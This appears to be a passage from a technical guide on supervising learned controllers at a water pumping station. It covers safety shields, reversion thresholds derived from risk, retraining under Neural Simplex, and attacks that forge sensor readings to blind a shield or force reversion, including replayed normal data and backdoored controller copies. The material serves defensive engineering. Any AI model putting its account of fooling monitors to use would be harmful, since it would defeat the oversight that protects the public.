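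The cause was Triton, also called Trisis, malicious software written to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The intruders stayed in the network and ran their programs several more times. A second outage in August involved six safety controllers instead of one. Each outage lasted about a week. Some of the controllers protected burners, and Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

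The intruders probably did not mean to stop the plant. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged* alleges that their software caused a fault, which led the safety system to start two automatic emergency shutdowns. Anyone looking only at the equipment would have seen a failed safety system, and such failures usually have ordinary causes.

Other signs of an attack appeared outside the safety controllers. When security specialists finally investigated, they found remote-desktop sessions running from the office network to the engineers' workstations, and that the company's antivirus software had flagged a known hacking tool. Someone who had compared those records with the time of the June outage might well have suspected an intruder.

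Accounts differ on who missed the opportunity in June. Gutmanis said the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, collected logs, examined the system and wrongly treated the problem as mechanical. Schneider told Dark Reading that its staff were not on site and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had erased the processors' memory, so the laboratory could not tell whether an attack had caused the failure. It found no fault in the components and returned them.

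According to Schneider, that clean result was itself a warning. When a safety controller shuts down a plant and then passes its tests, somebody should look for a cause outside the controller. The lost memory is also why the pattern alert includes an instruction not to restart or power down the equipment. If staff must cut the power for safety, they should first save what they can.

In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) note that the plant consulted cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. They recommend training operators to consider an attack as a possible cause when they handle system faults, and deciding in advance which outside team to call. They also suggest an alarm whenever a safety system enters programming mode. The equivalent for a shield is an alert whenever someone opens its settings for editing, even if they change nothing.

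The Saudi plant case shows what can happen when a company chooses investigators by the type of equipment that failed. It is not evidence that an intruder would show up in a shield log, because the failure was in a safety system and no learned controller was involved. At the pumping station, engineers and security staff should jointly investigate every level-switch trip and shield failure from the first day. These events should be rare enough for this to add little work. Ordinary rises in the intervention rate are far more common, so engineers can investigate those alone at first and pass any they cannot explain to security staff.

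### Human oversight, drift and lost skills

Under the December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, people are responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out much of the benefit of a learned pump controller, because nobody can approve 1,440 speed settings a day at each of 40 stations.

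The guidance offers a more practical option for AI that actively updates control logic. Operators can use safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for a person to step in. The control-room alarm is one such trigger. The shield handles routine corrections, and when it fails to hold the level, the alarm alerts the operator, who decides what to do.

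The agencies warn that a model can drift, becoming less accurate when new data no longer resembles its training data or when the plant changes its production process. They ask operators to test the model's accuracy regularly and to keep a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to do maintenance or restore a backup. The people who change a process are often not the ones who watch the model, so the utility should attach its calendar of planned work and tariff changes to every trend alert. With that calendar, the engineers in the earlier example would have seen the new night tariff immediately.

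The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and may misread the AI's output. They recommend written procedures for AI-related incidents and training in how to check that output by other means, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and the operator's own senses. They want the incident response plan to cover both failures of the AI system and attacks on it, with steps for bypassing or replacing the system. A working shield can make the loss of skill worse, because it handles the near misses that once gave operators practice.

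Drills can replace some of that practice, but only if they test whether people notice a problem. In the roughly ten months before the blowout, the Oklahoma rig held 76 drills for gas entering a well. The drillers ran 59 percent of these themselves, and even when somebody else was in charge, the scenario was often described aloud instead of simulated. One driller said a supervisor hadn't tested him with a simulated inflow in years. At the water utility, a supervisor could send a false high tank level to one operator's screen while a second operator watches the real tank, then time how long the first takes to reach for the pump control.

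## When should the plant return to conventional control?

The pumping station has three intervention episodes on an ordinary day, and the learned controller carries on as before after each one. Reversion is a bigger step, in which staff take the learned controller out of service and run the pump under conventional control until somebody clears the learned controller to return.

A shield intervention works like what process engineers call an interlock, and reversion to conventional control should work like a trip. HSE defines interlocks as blocking a dangerous control action and resetting themselves, whereas trips should not reset themselves unless the designers can justify it. IEC 61511 is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its first edition, IEC (2003), requires a system that has put the process in a safe state to keep it there until somebody starts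 a reset, unless the design specifies otherwise.

A switching shield's backup may hold control for an hour, but this is still an override because nobody has judged the learned controller unfit for service.

### A limit derived from risk

How many episodes are too many? One way to decide is to work backwards from the accident. At the station this is an overflow, which happens if the shield fails to hold the level and the level switch then fails to stop the pump:

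overflows per year = episodes per year × chance the shield fails × chance the switch fails.

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are three episodes a day, or 1,095 a year. If the shield fails to contain 1 episode in 10,000, the switch is needed about 0.11 times a year. If the switch fails 1 time in 1,000, the tank overflows about 1.1 times in 10,000 years, which is within the utility's limit of 2 times in 10,000 years.

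| Episodes per day | Demands on the switch per year | Overflows per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 5.5 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 27 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

Doubling the usual episode rate would breach the limit, which is reached at about 5.5 episodes a day. Demands alone would give little warning, since they are expected only once every nine years at the station. A detector on the episode count would pick up a doubling in about six days.

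The calculation also shows that a breach of this kind is not an emergency, so engineers have time to look for a cause before they decide. A month at the doubled rate adds 90 episodes, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of an overflow, which makes the extra risk for the month about 1 in 110,000. This conclusion holds only while the two failure probabilities are right.

### Are the failure probabilities believable?

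The figure of 1 in 10,000 for the shield combines how often an episode would reach the level switch without a shield and how often the shield fails to prevent it. Many episodes would never have reached the switch anyway, because the town usually draws more water than the shield assumes. Perhaps only 1 episode in 1,000 would have reached it, and the shield failed in 1 of every 10 of those. That would produce the same overall figure but support a much weaker claim about the shield.

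The difference matters because the IEC limits the risk reduction engineers can claim for a control system not built to the safety standards to less than a factor of 10. If every episode would otherwise have reached the switch, a shield credited with that reduction would leave about 110 demands a year on the switch, and the overflow rate would be some 550 times the limit. To claim a factor of 10,000 for the shield alone, engineers would have to build it to safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four. They should therefore use the logged outflow to recalculate how far each past episode would have gone without the shield.

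They can also look for failures directly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the shield fails less than once in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 episodes without a failure, by the same rule as for a level switch with no demands. One station would need 27 years to collect that many episodes, while forty similar stations together would need about eight months.

The level switch needs the same scrutiny. A hidden fault in a safety system shows up only when the system is tested or needed, so the chance that the system fails when needed depends on how often staff test it. For a simple system with no backup components, this chance averages about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, give an example of a sensor, a logic solver and a valve that together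 have 4.1 dangerous hidden failures per million hours. To keep the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000, staff would have to test them every 488 hours, or about 18 times a year. If the station's switch had the same failure rate and staff tested it once a year, it would fail about 1 time in 56 when needed, and the overflow rate would be ten times the limit.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the shield and the switch fail independently. Suppose that 1 percent of shield failures have a cause that also disables the switch, such as a jammed contactor that both use to stop the pump. The overflow rate then rises to about 12 in 10,000, six times the limit, although neither device looks worse when tested alone. IEC requires an assessment of such common causes and gives the example of something that could plug both a relief valve and a sensor.

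A worn pump drive can raise both the episode rate and the chance that the shield fails. If episodes double and the shield becomes five times as likely to fail, the risk rises tenfold. Loosening the shield lowers the episode count, and therefore the calculated risk, while the real risk goes up. The limit of 5.5 episodes a day is useful when a rise has a known, harmless cause, such as a new tariff. An unexplained change calls for stricter treatment, whatever the episode rate.

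### When demands exceed the design assumption

IEC 61511 already requires designers to record the expected sources and rate of demands on each safety function. It also requires procedures for assessing the actual rate during operation, to verify the risk assessment's assumptions. This requirement does not set a rate at which the plant must stop. According to IEC (2020), which explains the changes in the standard's 2016 edition, operators should collect performance data continuously, compare it periodically with the risk assessment and the safety requirements, and correct deviations.

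An assumed demand rate may have little evidence behind it. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a refinery heater whose designers expected a demand on its fuel-gas trip about once every 30 years, based on past experience and planned maintenance. Nobody can check such a figure in the first few years of operation. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* calculates that when real demands exceed the assumed rate, accidents can exceed the tolerable rate nearly tenfold, even though the safety system meets its own target. The paper recommends that designers never assume fewer than about one demand in ten years. The pumping station's assumed rate of one in nine years only just complies. Unlike the heater, the station has a shield log, and a rise in episodes can cast doubt on the assumed rate long before an extra demand occurs.

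More frequent demands also require a better safety system. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example, a system that faces two demands a year may fail on 5 in 1,000 of them, but one that faces 20 a year may fail on only 0.5 in 1,000, which raises the requirement from integrity level 2 to level 3. Above one demand a year, the standard also classes the function as high-demand, and a level 2 function then needs enough redundancy to survive one hardware fault. If the shield's failure rate stayed the same, the station would reach one demand a year at about 27 episodes a day.

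Conventional control also places demands on the switch, so reverting to it would not eliminate the risk. IEC forbids assuming fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or 0.088 a year, for a control system outside the standard. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. The lowest overflow rate the utility could claim for conventional control is therefore about 0.9 in 10,000 a year, compared with 1.1 for the learned controller on ordinary days and 2.2 at double the usual rate. Reverting would cut the calculated risk by a little over half at the doubled rate, and by much more if somebody had tampered with the controller.

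If the level switch is faulty, returning to conventional control is not enough. IEC requires the utility either to put the plant in a safe state or to repair the fault promptly, with temporary measures in the meantime that reduce risk at least as much as the working system did. The utility might lower the tank's operating limit by a metre and send someone to watch the level until the repair is complete.

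### Reactor scrams as a precedent

American nuclear regulation has attached official responses to a count of protective actions since 2000. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, started either automatically or by an operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates a rate for each reactor from the previous four quarters:

rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours critical.

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. 7,000 hours is about a year's operation at 80 percent of capacity. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives three thresholds that separate four colour-coded bands.

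| Scrams per 7,000 hours | Band | Basis for the band's lower threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | None | The owner corrects problems under routine inspection |
| Above 3 | White | About 95 percent of plants had stayed below it | The regulator may increase oversight |
| Above 6 | Yellow | Added core-damage risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | The regulator takes specific actions |
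| Above 25 | Red | Added core-damage risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | The regulator treats the loss of safety margin as unacceptable |

The regulator based the first threshold on plant records and the other two on risk models. For the first, it took the highest rate each plant had recorded and chose a value that about 95 percent of plants had stayed below. It chose this method over the average plus two standard deviations because a few very poor plants would have raised that figure and made the test more lenient. It then used risk models to check that a plant at the threshold would add less than 1 in 100,000 a year to its core-damage risk. For the higher thresholds, analysts increased the scram rate in models of several plants until the added risk reached the chosen values.

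A plant can cross the first threshold with few events. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, describes how a fourth unplanned scram moved Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey into the white band in 2016. He sees the white band as a warning that comes before declining performance affects risk. The wider oversight scheme combines scram rates with other indicators and inspection findings, and its most severe category requires the reactor to stay shut down until its owner has corrected the problems.

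Scrams correspond more closely to demands on the level switch than to shield interventions. An unplanned power change of more than 20 percent, which the regulator counts separately, is closer to an intervention. The regulator treats these changes as an early indicator of scrams and other serious events, and in tests on past data they were among the measures that best matched its earlier judgements of plants. But it could not tie them directly to risk, so it gave them only a first threshold. The station's limit of 5.5 episodes a day should be treated with similar caution, because it depends entirely on the assumed link between episodes and overflows.

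### Counting an action can discourage it

In 2000, some people in the nuclear industry worried that if manual scrams counted against a plant, an operator might hesitate to start one during an event that called for it. The regulator agreed to try an alternative measure, which NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defines. It would count any unplanned shutdown, by whatever means, that took the reactor out of criticality within 15 minutes of the first step.

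The six-month pilot began that October but could not distinguish between the two measures, because the participating plants reported the same eight events under both. A review of every scram that American plants had reported in 2000 was more useful. According to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002), the replacement would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams. A simple clarification could have captured six, but the working group found no simple and effective wording for the other seven.

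The regulator kept the original count, partly because of those omissions and partly because the replacement would still have given operators an incentive to protect the plant's record by delaying a shutdown. Neither notice cites a case in which an operator hesitated, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

Definitions have caused trouble since then. In April 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) proposed on the industry's behalf that the regulator drop a related indicator, which counts scrams with complications. Every such event is already in the main scram count, and four of the eight formal questions about definitions since 2022 were about this indicator.

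If managers rank stations by the hours their learned controllers stay in service, an operator with a doubtful level reading has a reason to delay manual reversion. The water utility can avoid part of this problem because an operator cannot prevent a shield intervention by hesitating. The log should record every manual reversion and its reason, but the utility should not set a target for the number. Engineers need protection from the same pressure, because they could lower the episode count by loosening the shield.

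### Graded responses

The station can combine the two methods of setting scram thresholds. Suppose that 38 of the utility's 40 stations have never averaged more than 4 episodes a day over any 30-day period. The first threshold is then 4 episodes a day. The calculated risk at that rate is 1.5 overflows per 10,000 years, which is within the limit. The second threshold is 5.5 episodes a day, the rate at which the calculated risk reaches the limit.

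| Finding | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day average of 4 or less, with no unexplained change | Continue, and review the log monthly | Control engineer |
| 30-day average above 4 | Find the cause; meanwhile, lower the controller's upper level limit or restrict it to staffed hours | Control engineer |
| 30-day average above 5.5 | Revert within a day, unless a fresh calculation shows that the risk is still within the limit | Control engineer and operations manager |
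| Shield not responding, a demand on the level switch, or an unauthorised change to the controller or shield | Revert at once | Automatic, or the operator on duty |

Restricting the controller is often better than removing it. If most episodes occur at the high-level limit, taking control away from it at 3.7 m keeps the pump away from that limit and preserves some of the energy savings. The engineers must log the new limit as they would any other retuning.

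SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, recommends a similarly graded response to failures of safety equipment. Its 2008 guideline gives the example of 500 smoke detectors that are expected to have four dangerous failures a year. If the actual number is as expected, the operator still considers removing the cause. If it is higher, the operator must analyse the cause and consider countermeasures such as more frequent tests. SINTEF last updated the guidance in its *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023).

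Any finding in the last row of the station's table is grounds for returning to conventional control, whatever the episode rate. Each of those findings undermines a probability in the risk calculation, so comparing the episode count with 5.5 would be meaningless. Automatic reversion also carries a risk, because an attacker may want to force it.

### Changing over without a jolt

Conventional control has to take over a moving process. Suppose the station's conventional scheme aims for a level of 3.5 m and sets the pump speed in percent as

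speed = 50 × (3.5 − level) + I,

where the level is in metres and I is a running correction that grows while the tank is too low and shrinks while it is too high. At the moment of reversion the level is 3.8 m and the pump is at 60 percent. If I still has the value of 35 from the last time the scheme ran, the formula gives 20 percent. The command drops by 40 points at once, and the drive needs two minutes to follow it.

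Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by setting I so that the new scheme's first command equals the current speed. Here I must be 75, because 75 − 15 = 60. The correction then shrinks while the level stays above 3.5 m, and the pump slows gradually. The conventional scheme can run in the background and adjust I to match the executed speed, so that it is ready to take over at any moment.

Safety should always take priority over a smooth handover. If the pump is running too fast for the level, the handover should not hold its speed. The shield should therefore stay active during the changeover and check the conventional scheme's commands too. If the shield has failed, the conventional scheme needs its own rule for slowing the pump near the limit.

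Keeping the shield active also helps diagnose the cause of the interventions. If they continue at the same tank levels under conventional control, the learned controller is probably not their only cause, and a worn pump, a faulty sensor or a retuned shield becomes more likely. If they stop, the evidence against the learned controller is weaker than it seems, because conventional control aims for 3.5 m and rarely takes the tank near 4.0 m.

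### Retraining and returning: Neural Simplex

In early versions of Simplex, the learned controller stayed disabled after a switch until somebody re-enabled it by hand. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, automate the return and try to correct the controller first. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The backup takes over after an unrecoverable proposal, as in ordinary Simplex.
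2. While the backup runs the plant, the learned controller continues to propose actions in the background. A simulation calculates what each would have done one step later.
3. A training algorithm updates the controller with these results, giving a large penalty to every unrecoverable proposal.
4. The learned controller regains control once the plant meets a return condition that is stricter than the condition for switching away.

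The stricter condition prevents rapid switching between controllers. In one version, the system simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if the simulation triggers no new switch. In another, the plant must be some distance from the switching boundary before the learned controller resumes. A simulated rover at its full speed of 0.8 m/s switched to the backup if its next position would be within 0.41 m of an obstacle. With the published settings, it had to be at least 0.81 m from any obstacle before the learned controller could resume.

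The rover made 10,000 trips, and the backup took over in 456 of them, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the controller from 1,000 starting positions without a backup. Retraining reduced the number of trips with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of the original training helped less than those 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the rover had encountered.

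After 20,000 updates of retraining, unrecoverable trips had fallen to 79, but the average reward was slightly worse than before and more trips ran out of time. A controller that returns to service partway through retraining may therefore be safer than the old one but worse at its task.

In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately left the controller undertrained. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The result shows that retraining can repair an undertrained controller. It is weaker evidence about a mature controller whose plant has changed, because the one-step simulation would need an accurate model of the changed plant.

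Researchers disagree about whether the controller should learn from the backup's actions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* never uses them as training examples, since a controller that imitates a cautious backup may perform worse. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers to use them, because this requires no simulation and has less overhead. For a water tank, the simulation is a single mass-balance equation, so avoiding it is a weak reason to train on the backup's actions instead of the controller's own proposals. The choice is harder for a chemical reactor that has no good model to simulate.

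Both schemes suit overrides better than reversion. Their return conditions depend on whether the plant is in a safe state, so a tampered controller could meet them as easily as a sound one. Retraining also produces a new controller, with a new hash and no record of past behaviour. If false sensor readings caused the original switch, the controller may learn from them. An infrastructure operator would do better to retrain a copy offline and approve it like any other update.

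### Evidence for a return to service

The station needs a minimum time out and positive evidence before it returns the learned controller to service. It can't wait for the intervention rate to fall below the threshold, because the rate drops to zero as soon as the controller is out of service. After a reversion triggered by the episode rate, seven days would cover a full weekly cycle of water use and give engineers time to investigate. After suspected tampering, the controller should stay out of service until security staff close the case.

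During that time, the engineers could collect the following evidence.

| Check | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Evidence from outside the shield log confirms it, and staff have corrected it or included it in the risk calculation | Two causes may overlap |
| Software | The hashes match the approved versions, and the replay test reproduces the weeks before reversion | A backdoor in the approved copy would pass |
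| Background running | The controller proposes speeds for seven days without controlling the pump, and the shield checks them | The tank rarely comes near its limits |
| Simulation | The controller handles past near-limit states and the conditions that led to reversion | The model may omit the real fault |
| Safety layers | The shield and level switch pass their tests | A test may not reproduce a real demand |

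A bad controller could pass the background run because the run may not test it where it fails. The controller makes 10,080 proposals over seven days, but conventional control seldom takes the tank above 3.8 m, where two of the controller's three usual daily episodes begin. The simulation fills part of that gap by starting from the near-limit states in the log.

The controller can then return in stages, first during staffed hours with a lower level limit, and then for a trial week of normal operation. At its usual rate, it should have about 21 episodes that week. If it has 28 or fewer, the engineers can rule out a rate above 5.5 a day with about 95 percent confidence. A sound controller would pass this test about 19 times in 20. The trial should include nights with cheap electricity, because episodes are more common then and leaving those nights out would lower the count even if the controller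 were faulty.

The first evening is too short to judge the rate. Two episodes in six hours is a rate of 8 a day, but a controller running at its normal rate has about a 17 percent chance of at least two episodes in six hours. Similarly, the nuclear regulator's pilot displayed no rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters, because a single shutdown could then push the rate over the first threshold.

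The control engineer and the operations manager should both approve the learned controller's return to service, and security staff should join them if tampering was ever a possibility. The approval should name the controller and shield versions, and the engineers should restart the baseline if either has changed. If the trial week fails, the controller goes back out of service, and the engineers should assume that the cause they identified was wrong or incomplete.

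## Can an attacker falsify or exploit the record?

Every alert and reversion rule described so far depends on the shield's measurements, which an attacker may be able to change. Suppose the tank level is really 3.82 m and the pump is at 60 percent, but an attacker has made the level sensor read 0.3 m too low. The shield receives 3.52 m, calculates that the controller's proposal of 80 percent would lead to a peak of 3.76 m, and allows it, although the true peak could be 4.06 m. The log shows an ordinary step with 0.24 m to spare, and a replay test would find nothing wrong because both components responded correctly to the false reading.

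If a sensor reads 0.3 m too low and the shield holds the tank at an apparent 4.00 m, the real level will be 4.30 m. A sensor that reads 0.3 m too high causes needless interventions, because the shield slows the pump while the tank still has room. It also hides a shortage, since only 0.7 m of water is left when the reading reaches the lower limit of 1.0 m.

*Secure Safety Filter* reports experiments in which an ordinary shield had to keep a drone inside a square while the researchers falsified one position reading. The result depended on the size and type of the error. The drone left the square when they froze the reading, scaled it down, or shifted it by a quarter of the square's width. It stayed inside when they added random noise and, in simulation, when they shifted the reading by about 4 percent of the width. The improved shield, which allows for every plausible position, brought the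 drone back each time. However, its two position feeds in the flight tests were copies of one signal, so the tests did not cover independent sensors that disagree slightly even without an attack.

Attackers have hidden damage behind normal readings before. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Stuxnet worm reprogrammed an industrial controller to run motors at 1,410 Hz and then at 2 Hz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz. The information that reached the operators showed everything working correctly.

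### Forged readings and real conditions

An attacker can also change the plant without tampering with the sensors. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives the example of a phone that accurately reports a poor radio signal its owner has deliberately caused. Encryption and authentication can't detect this, because nobody has forged anything.

Water and power systems face the same problem. *Piping Botnet* (2018) calculated that an attacker controlling 1,355 internet-connected sprinklers could empty a standard water tower in an hour. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) describes attacks on electricity grids that switch many flexible loads together. Raising their demand lowers the grid's frequency, and cutting it raises the frequency. A shield on a nearby power converter would then respond to a real disturbance.

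A shield can contain such an attack only while its backup has enough capacity. Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated phone network by adding real traffic to one cell, the area that one base station serves. The network stayed within its limits with up to 2 extra sessions per period but exceeded them with 5. The shield received accurate load readings throughout and intervened correctly, but the backup could not shed enough traffic.

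Suppose an attacker hijacks sprinklers and raises the town's demand on the pumping station to 13 m³ a minute. The pump can deliver only 10, so the tank level falls by 0.06 m a minute even at full pump speed, and a tank at 3.0 m reaches the lower limit in 33 minutes. Returning to conventional control would not help, because the pump's capacity would be the same. The log would still be accurate, and its outflow readings would show that the controller was not the cause.

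### How many false channels can a shield tolerate?

Forged readings are a harder problem, and Al-Eryani works out when a shield can judge safety despite them. The analysis is based on counting measurement channels, each a single stream of readings. A plant is observable if its recent readings are enough to work out its state. It is k-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any k channels.

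The theorem covers a shield that has noise-free measurements and does not override the learned controller until the plant passes a set trigger point. Such a shield can tolerate q corrupt channels if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

To tolerate q false sensors, the shield must be able to determine the state from the sensors left after any 2q are removed, because the false ones cannot be identified beforehand. Suppose a tank has two level sensors, reading 3.6 m and 4.2 m, and one may be corrupt. Either reading could be the true level. A third, uncorrupted sensor would show which is correct by agreeing with it. Tolerating one false sensor therefore takes three sensors, so that one remains after any two are removed, and tolerating two takes five.

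The two sensors give the same readings when the tank is safe and the high sensor is wrong as when the tank is too full and the low sensor is wrong. A shield that reads only these sensors must therefore respond the same way in both cases, and better software or more training data cannot change that. If the shield intervenes, it may interrupt a controller that was running safely, and if it does not, it may miss a real danger.

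A shield in this position can still maintain safety, but doing so reduces availability, the time the learned controller is free to run. Al-Eryani simulated several rules under the same attack, with a safety limit of 1.

| Shield's rule | Highest value reached | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one plausible state, which the attacker can influence | 52.9 | Never |
| Hand over as soon as the plausible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
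| Act on the worst plausible state | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Act on the worst plausible state, using an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18, after passing the limit |

Acting on the worst plausible state kept the plant safe and let the learned controller run longer than handing over at the first disagreement did. The last row shows that delay can be a problem, because the shield needs several past readings to work out the plausible states and must then calculate how far each could have moved since.

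In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule for a simulated vehicle with eight sensors, three of which gave false readings. Four states were plausible, and the shield chose actions that kept all four within the limits. The researchers warn that the method may not scale to large systems, because the shield has to examine many combinations of sensors.

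### Measuring what safety depends on

Tan and colleagues showed that a shield can guarantee safety without knowing the whole state if the part hidden by corrupt sensors doesn't affect the safety limit. With one false sensor among the vehicle's eight, they could guarantee a speed limit in advance but not a position limit. Speed can be calculated from position readings alone, but calculating position from speed readings also requires the starting position. Likewise, a tank's net flow can be calculated from level readings alone, but calculating its level from flow readings also requires the starting level. The level sensor therefore deserves more protection than the flow meter.

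Al-Eryani measured the benefit on a simulated ring of six radio cells, with six channels from phones and two from trusted counters inside the base stations. If the shield had to know the load in every cell, it could tolerate one corrupt channel. It could tolerate two if the safety limit applied to one cell or to two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if the limit applied only to the total load. If the limit applied to three of the six cells, the shield could still tolerate only one.

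The gain also depended on the network's layout. Across 32 simulated networks, using only the total load raised the tolerable number in 78 percent of cases, but it never helped when the cells formed a one-way chain. Engineers also can't choose the safety limit just to suit the theorem. Watching only the total water in 40 tanks would make the measurements easier to defend, but one tank could overflow while the total stayed normal.

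### Trusted sensors

Trusted sensors made a larger difference. The table shows how many corrupt channels the same ring could tolerate when the shield had to know every cell's load. The last column is for an attacker who can reach the phones' channels but not the counters.

| Trusted counters | Any channel may be corrupt | Only the phones' channels may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
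| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the tolerable number rises from 2 to 6, which is all of the phones' channels, because three counters are enough to work out the state and the shield can ignore everything else. Knowing that two counters are trustworthy brings no gain.

The position of the counters matters as well as their number. The ring tolerated two corrupt channels when two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this result. Engineers should calculate the best positions from a model of their own plant.

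Real measurements also contain noise, which makes the plausible states harder to separate. For a shield that acts on the worst plausible state, safety still holds, but the learned controller can run without needless interruption only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here v is the largest possible noise over the period the shield examines, τ is the trigger point, and τ₀ is the highest value at which the controller should run undisturbed. γ measures how strongly a change in the safety quantity shows up in the channels that remain after the worst 2q are removed. In one example γ was 0.913 and the gap between τ and τ₀ was 0.10, so the network could tolerate noise up to about 0.046.

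A utility that estimates its plant model from data should check γ against a threshold instead of relying on a yes-or-no test of observability. Al-Eryani fitted a model with an error of only 0.14 percent, but the yes-or-no test still overstated the number of corrupt channels the network could tolerate, giving three instead of one. Requiring γ to be at least 0.001 gave the correct number.

All these figures come from a simplified linear model of a radio network, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms carry over, not the exact numbers. The theorem assumes that the shield reacts without delay and that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout, can influence the learned controller, and knows the plant model exactly. In the simulations, a 1 percent error in the attacker's model made the attack detectable 92 percent of the time, which gives a utility a good reason to keep its model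 confidential. None of the results cover an intruder who alters the base station itself or, at the pumping station, the shield.

### Forced reversion

A shield that acts on the worst plausible state stops an attacker from hiding a danger, but the attacker can still cause interventions. Al-Eryani notes that anyone who can drive the plant to the trigger point can make the backup take over at will, and that no shield that reads the channels the attacker uses can prevent this. At the pumping station, a falsely high level reading would be enough to trigger the backup.

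A single forced intervention does little harm because the learned controller soon regains control, but reversion can turn a short disturbance into a long outage. In the earlier example, false electricity prices caused 10 extra episodes a day. If the false prices had continued, the 30-day average would have passed the limit of 5.5 on the eighth day, and the controller would then have been out of service for at least a week. If all 40 stations took their prices from one compromised feed, they could reach the limit at about the same time.

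The attacker might want to raise the utility's energy bill or distract its engineers from another intrusion. More seriously, the attacker may have already altered the conventional controller and want the utility to switch to it. Staff should therefore check the conventional controller's software and settings as regularly as the learned controller's.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. An attacker who learns such a threshold can try to force the switch, so the utility has to decide which thresholds should trigger it automatically.

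Automatic reversion is fast, which matters when a failed shield could let the tank reach the level switch within minutes. Confirmation by a person is slower but harder to exploit, because an engineer can compare the logged prices with the supplier's or send someone to read a gauge. Confirmation works only if the person has evidence from outside the compromised system. An operator who relies on the same false level reading that the shield receives will probably confirm the wrong decision.

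| Trigger | How an attacker could cause it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Shield stops responding | Disable the shield or its connection | Automatic reversion |
| Level switch trips | Raise the real level, or interfere with the switch | Automatic reversion |
| Unauthorised change to the controller or shield | Alter the software or its settings | Automatic reversion |
| Episode rate passes its limit | Falsify prices or a sensor, or change real demand | Reversion within a day, after an engineer confirms the cause or fails to find one |
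| Level sensors disagree | Falsify either sensor | Shield acts on the more dangerous reading at once; operator checks a separate gauge before reverting |

An attacker can also force the automatic reversions in the table, but mostly by defeating something the station needs for safety. In that case, the utility should accept losing the learned controller. But an outsider can raise the episode rate while the shield and level switch still work, and the earlier risk calculation showed that an engineer then has time to check.

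### Independent evidence

The pumping station is easier to protect than the radio network because its shield needs only the level and the pump speed to enforce the upper limit. If engineers wire a pressure gauge and a speed sensor directly to the shield, it can enforce that limit even when every networked reading is false.

The gauge would then no longer be independent of the shield, so investigators would need another independent check. With three level sensors, the shield could use the middle reading. A single false sensor could not then hide a high level or make a normal level look high, because the middle reading never falls outside the range of the two correct readings.

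*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical copies can share the same faults. For example, a pressure gauge and an ultrasonic level sensor are a better pair than two ultrasonic sensors on one network. If an attacker who can falsify one sensor can also falsify another, engineers should count the two as one channel.

Cross-checks between readings catch careless forgeries, such as a level that rises while the pump is off, but they are less useful against an attacker who can make several readings agree. *Secure Safety Filter* points out that watching each sensor's statistics fails if the attacker replays old, normal readings. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents on how well their reports agreed. The trust score of an agent that was simply wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When false measurements misled all the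 agents consistently, no agent's score fell below 0.48, although the network had left its safe region. Any cross-check therefore needs at least one reading that the attacker cannot alter.

The same applies to the log, so the station should record the independent gauge's readings on a separate device that the control network cannot write to. The log should also keep any reading that the shield rejects.

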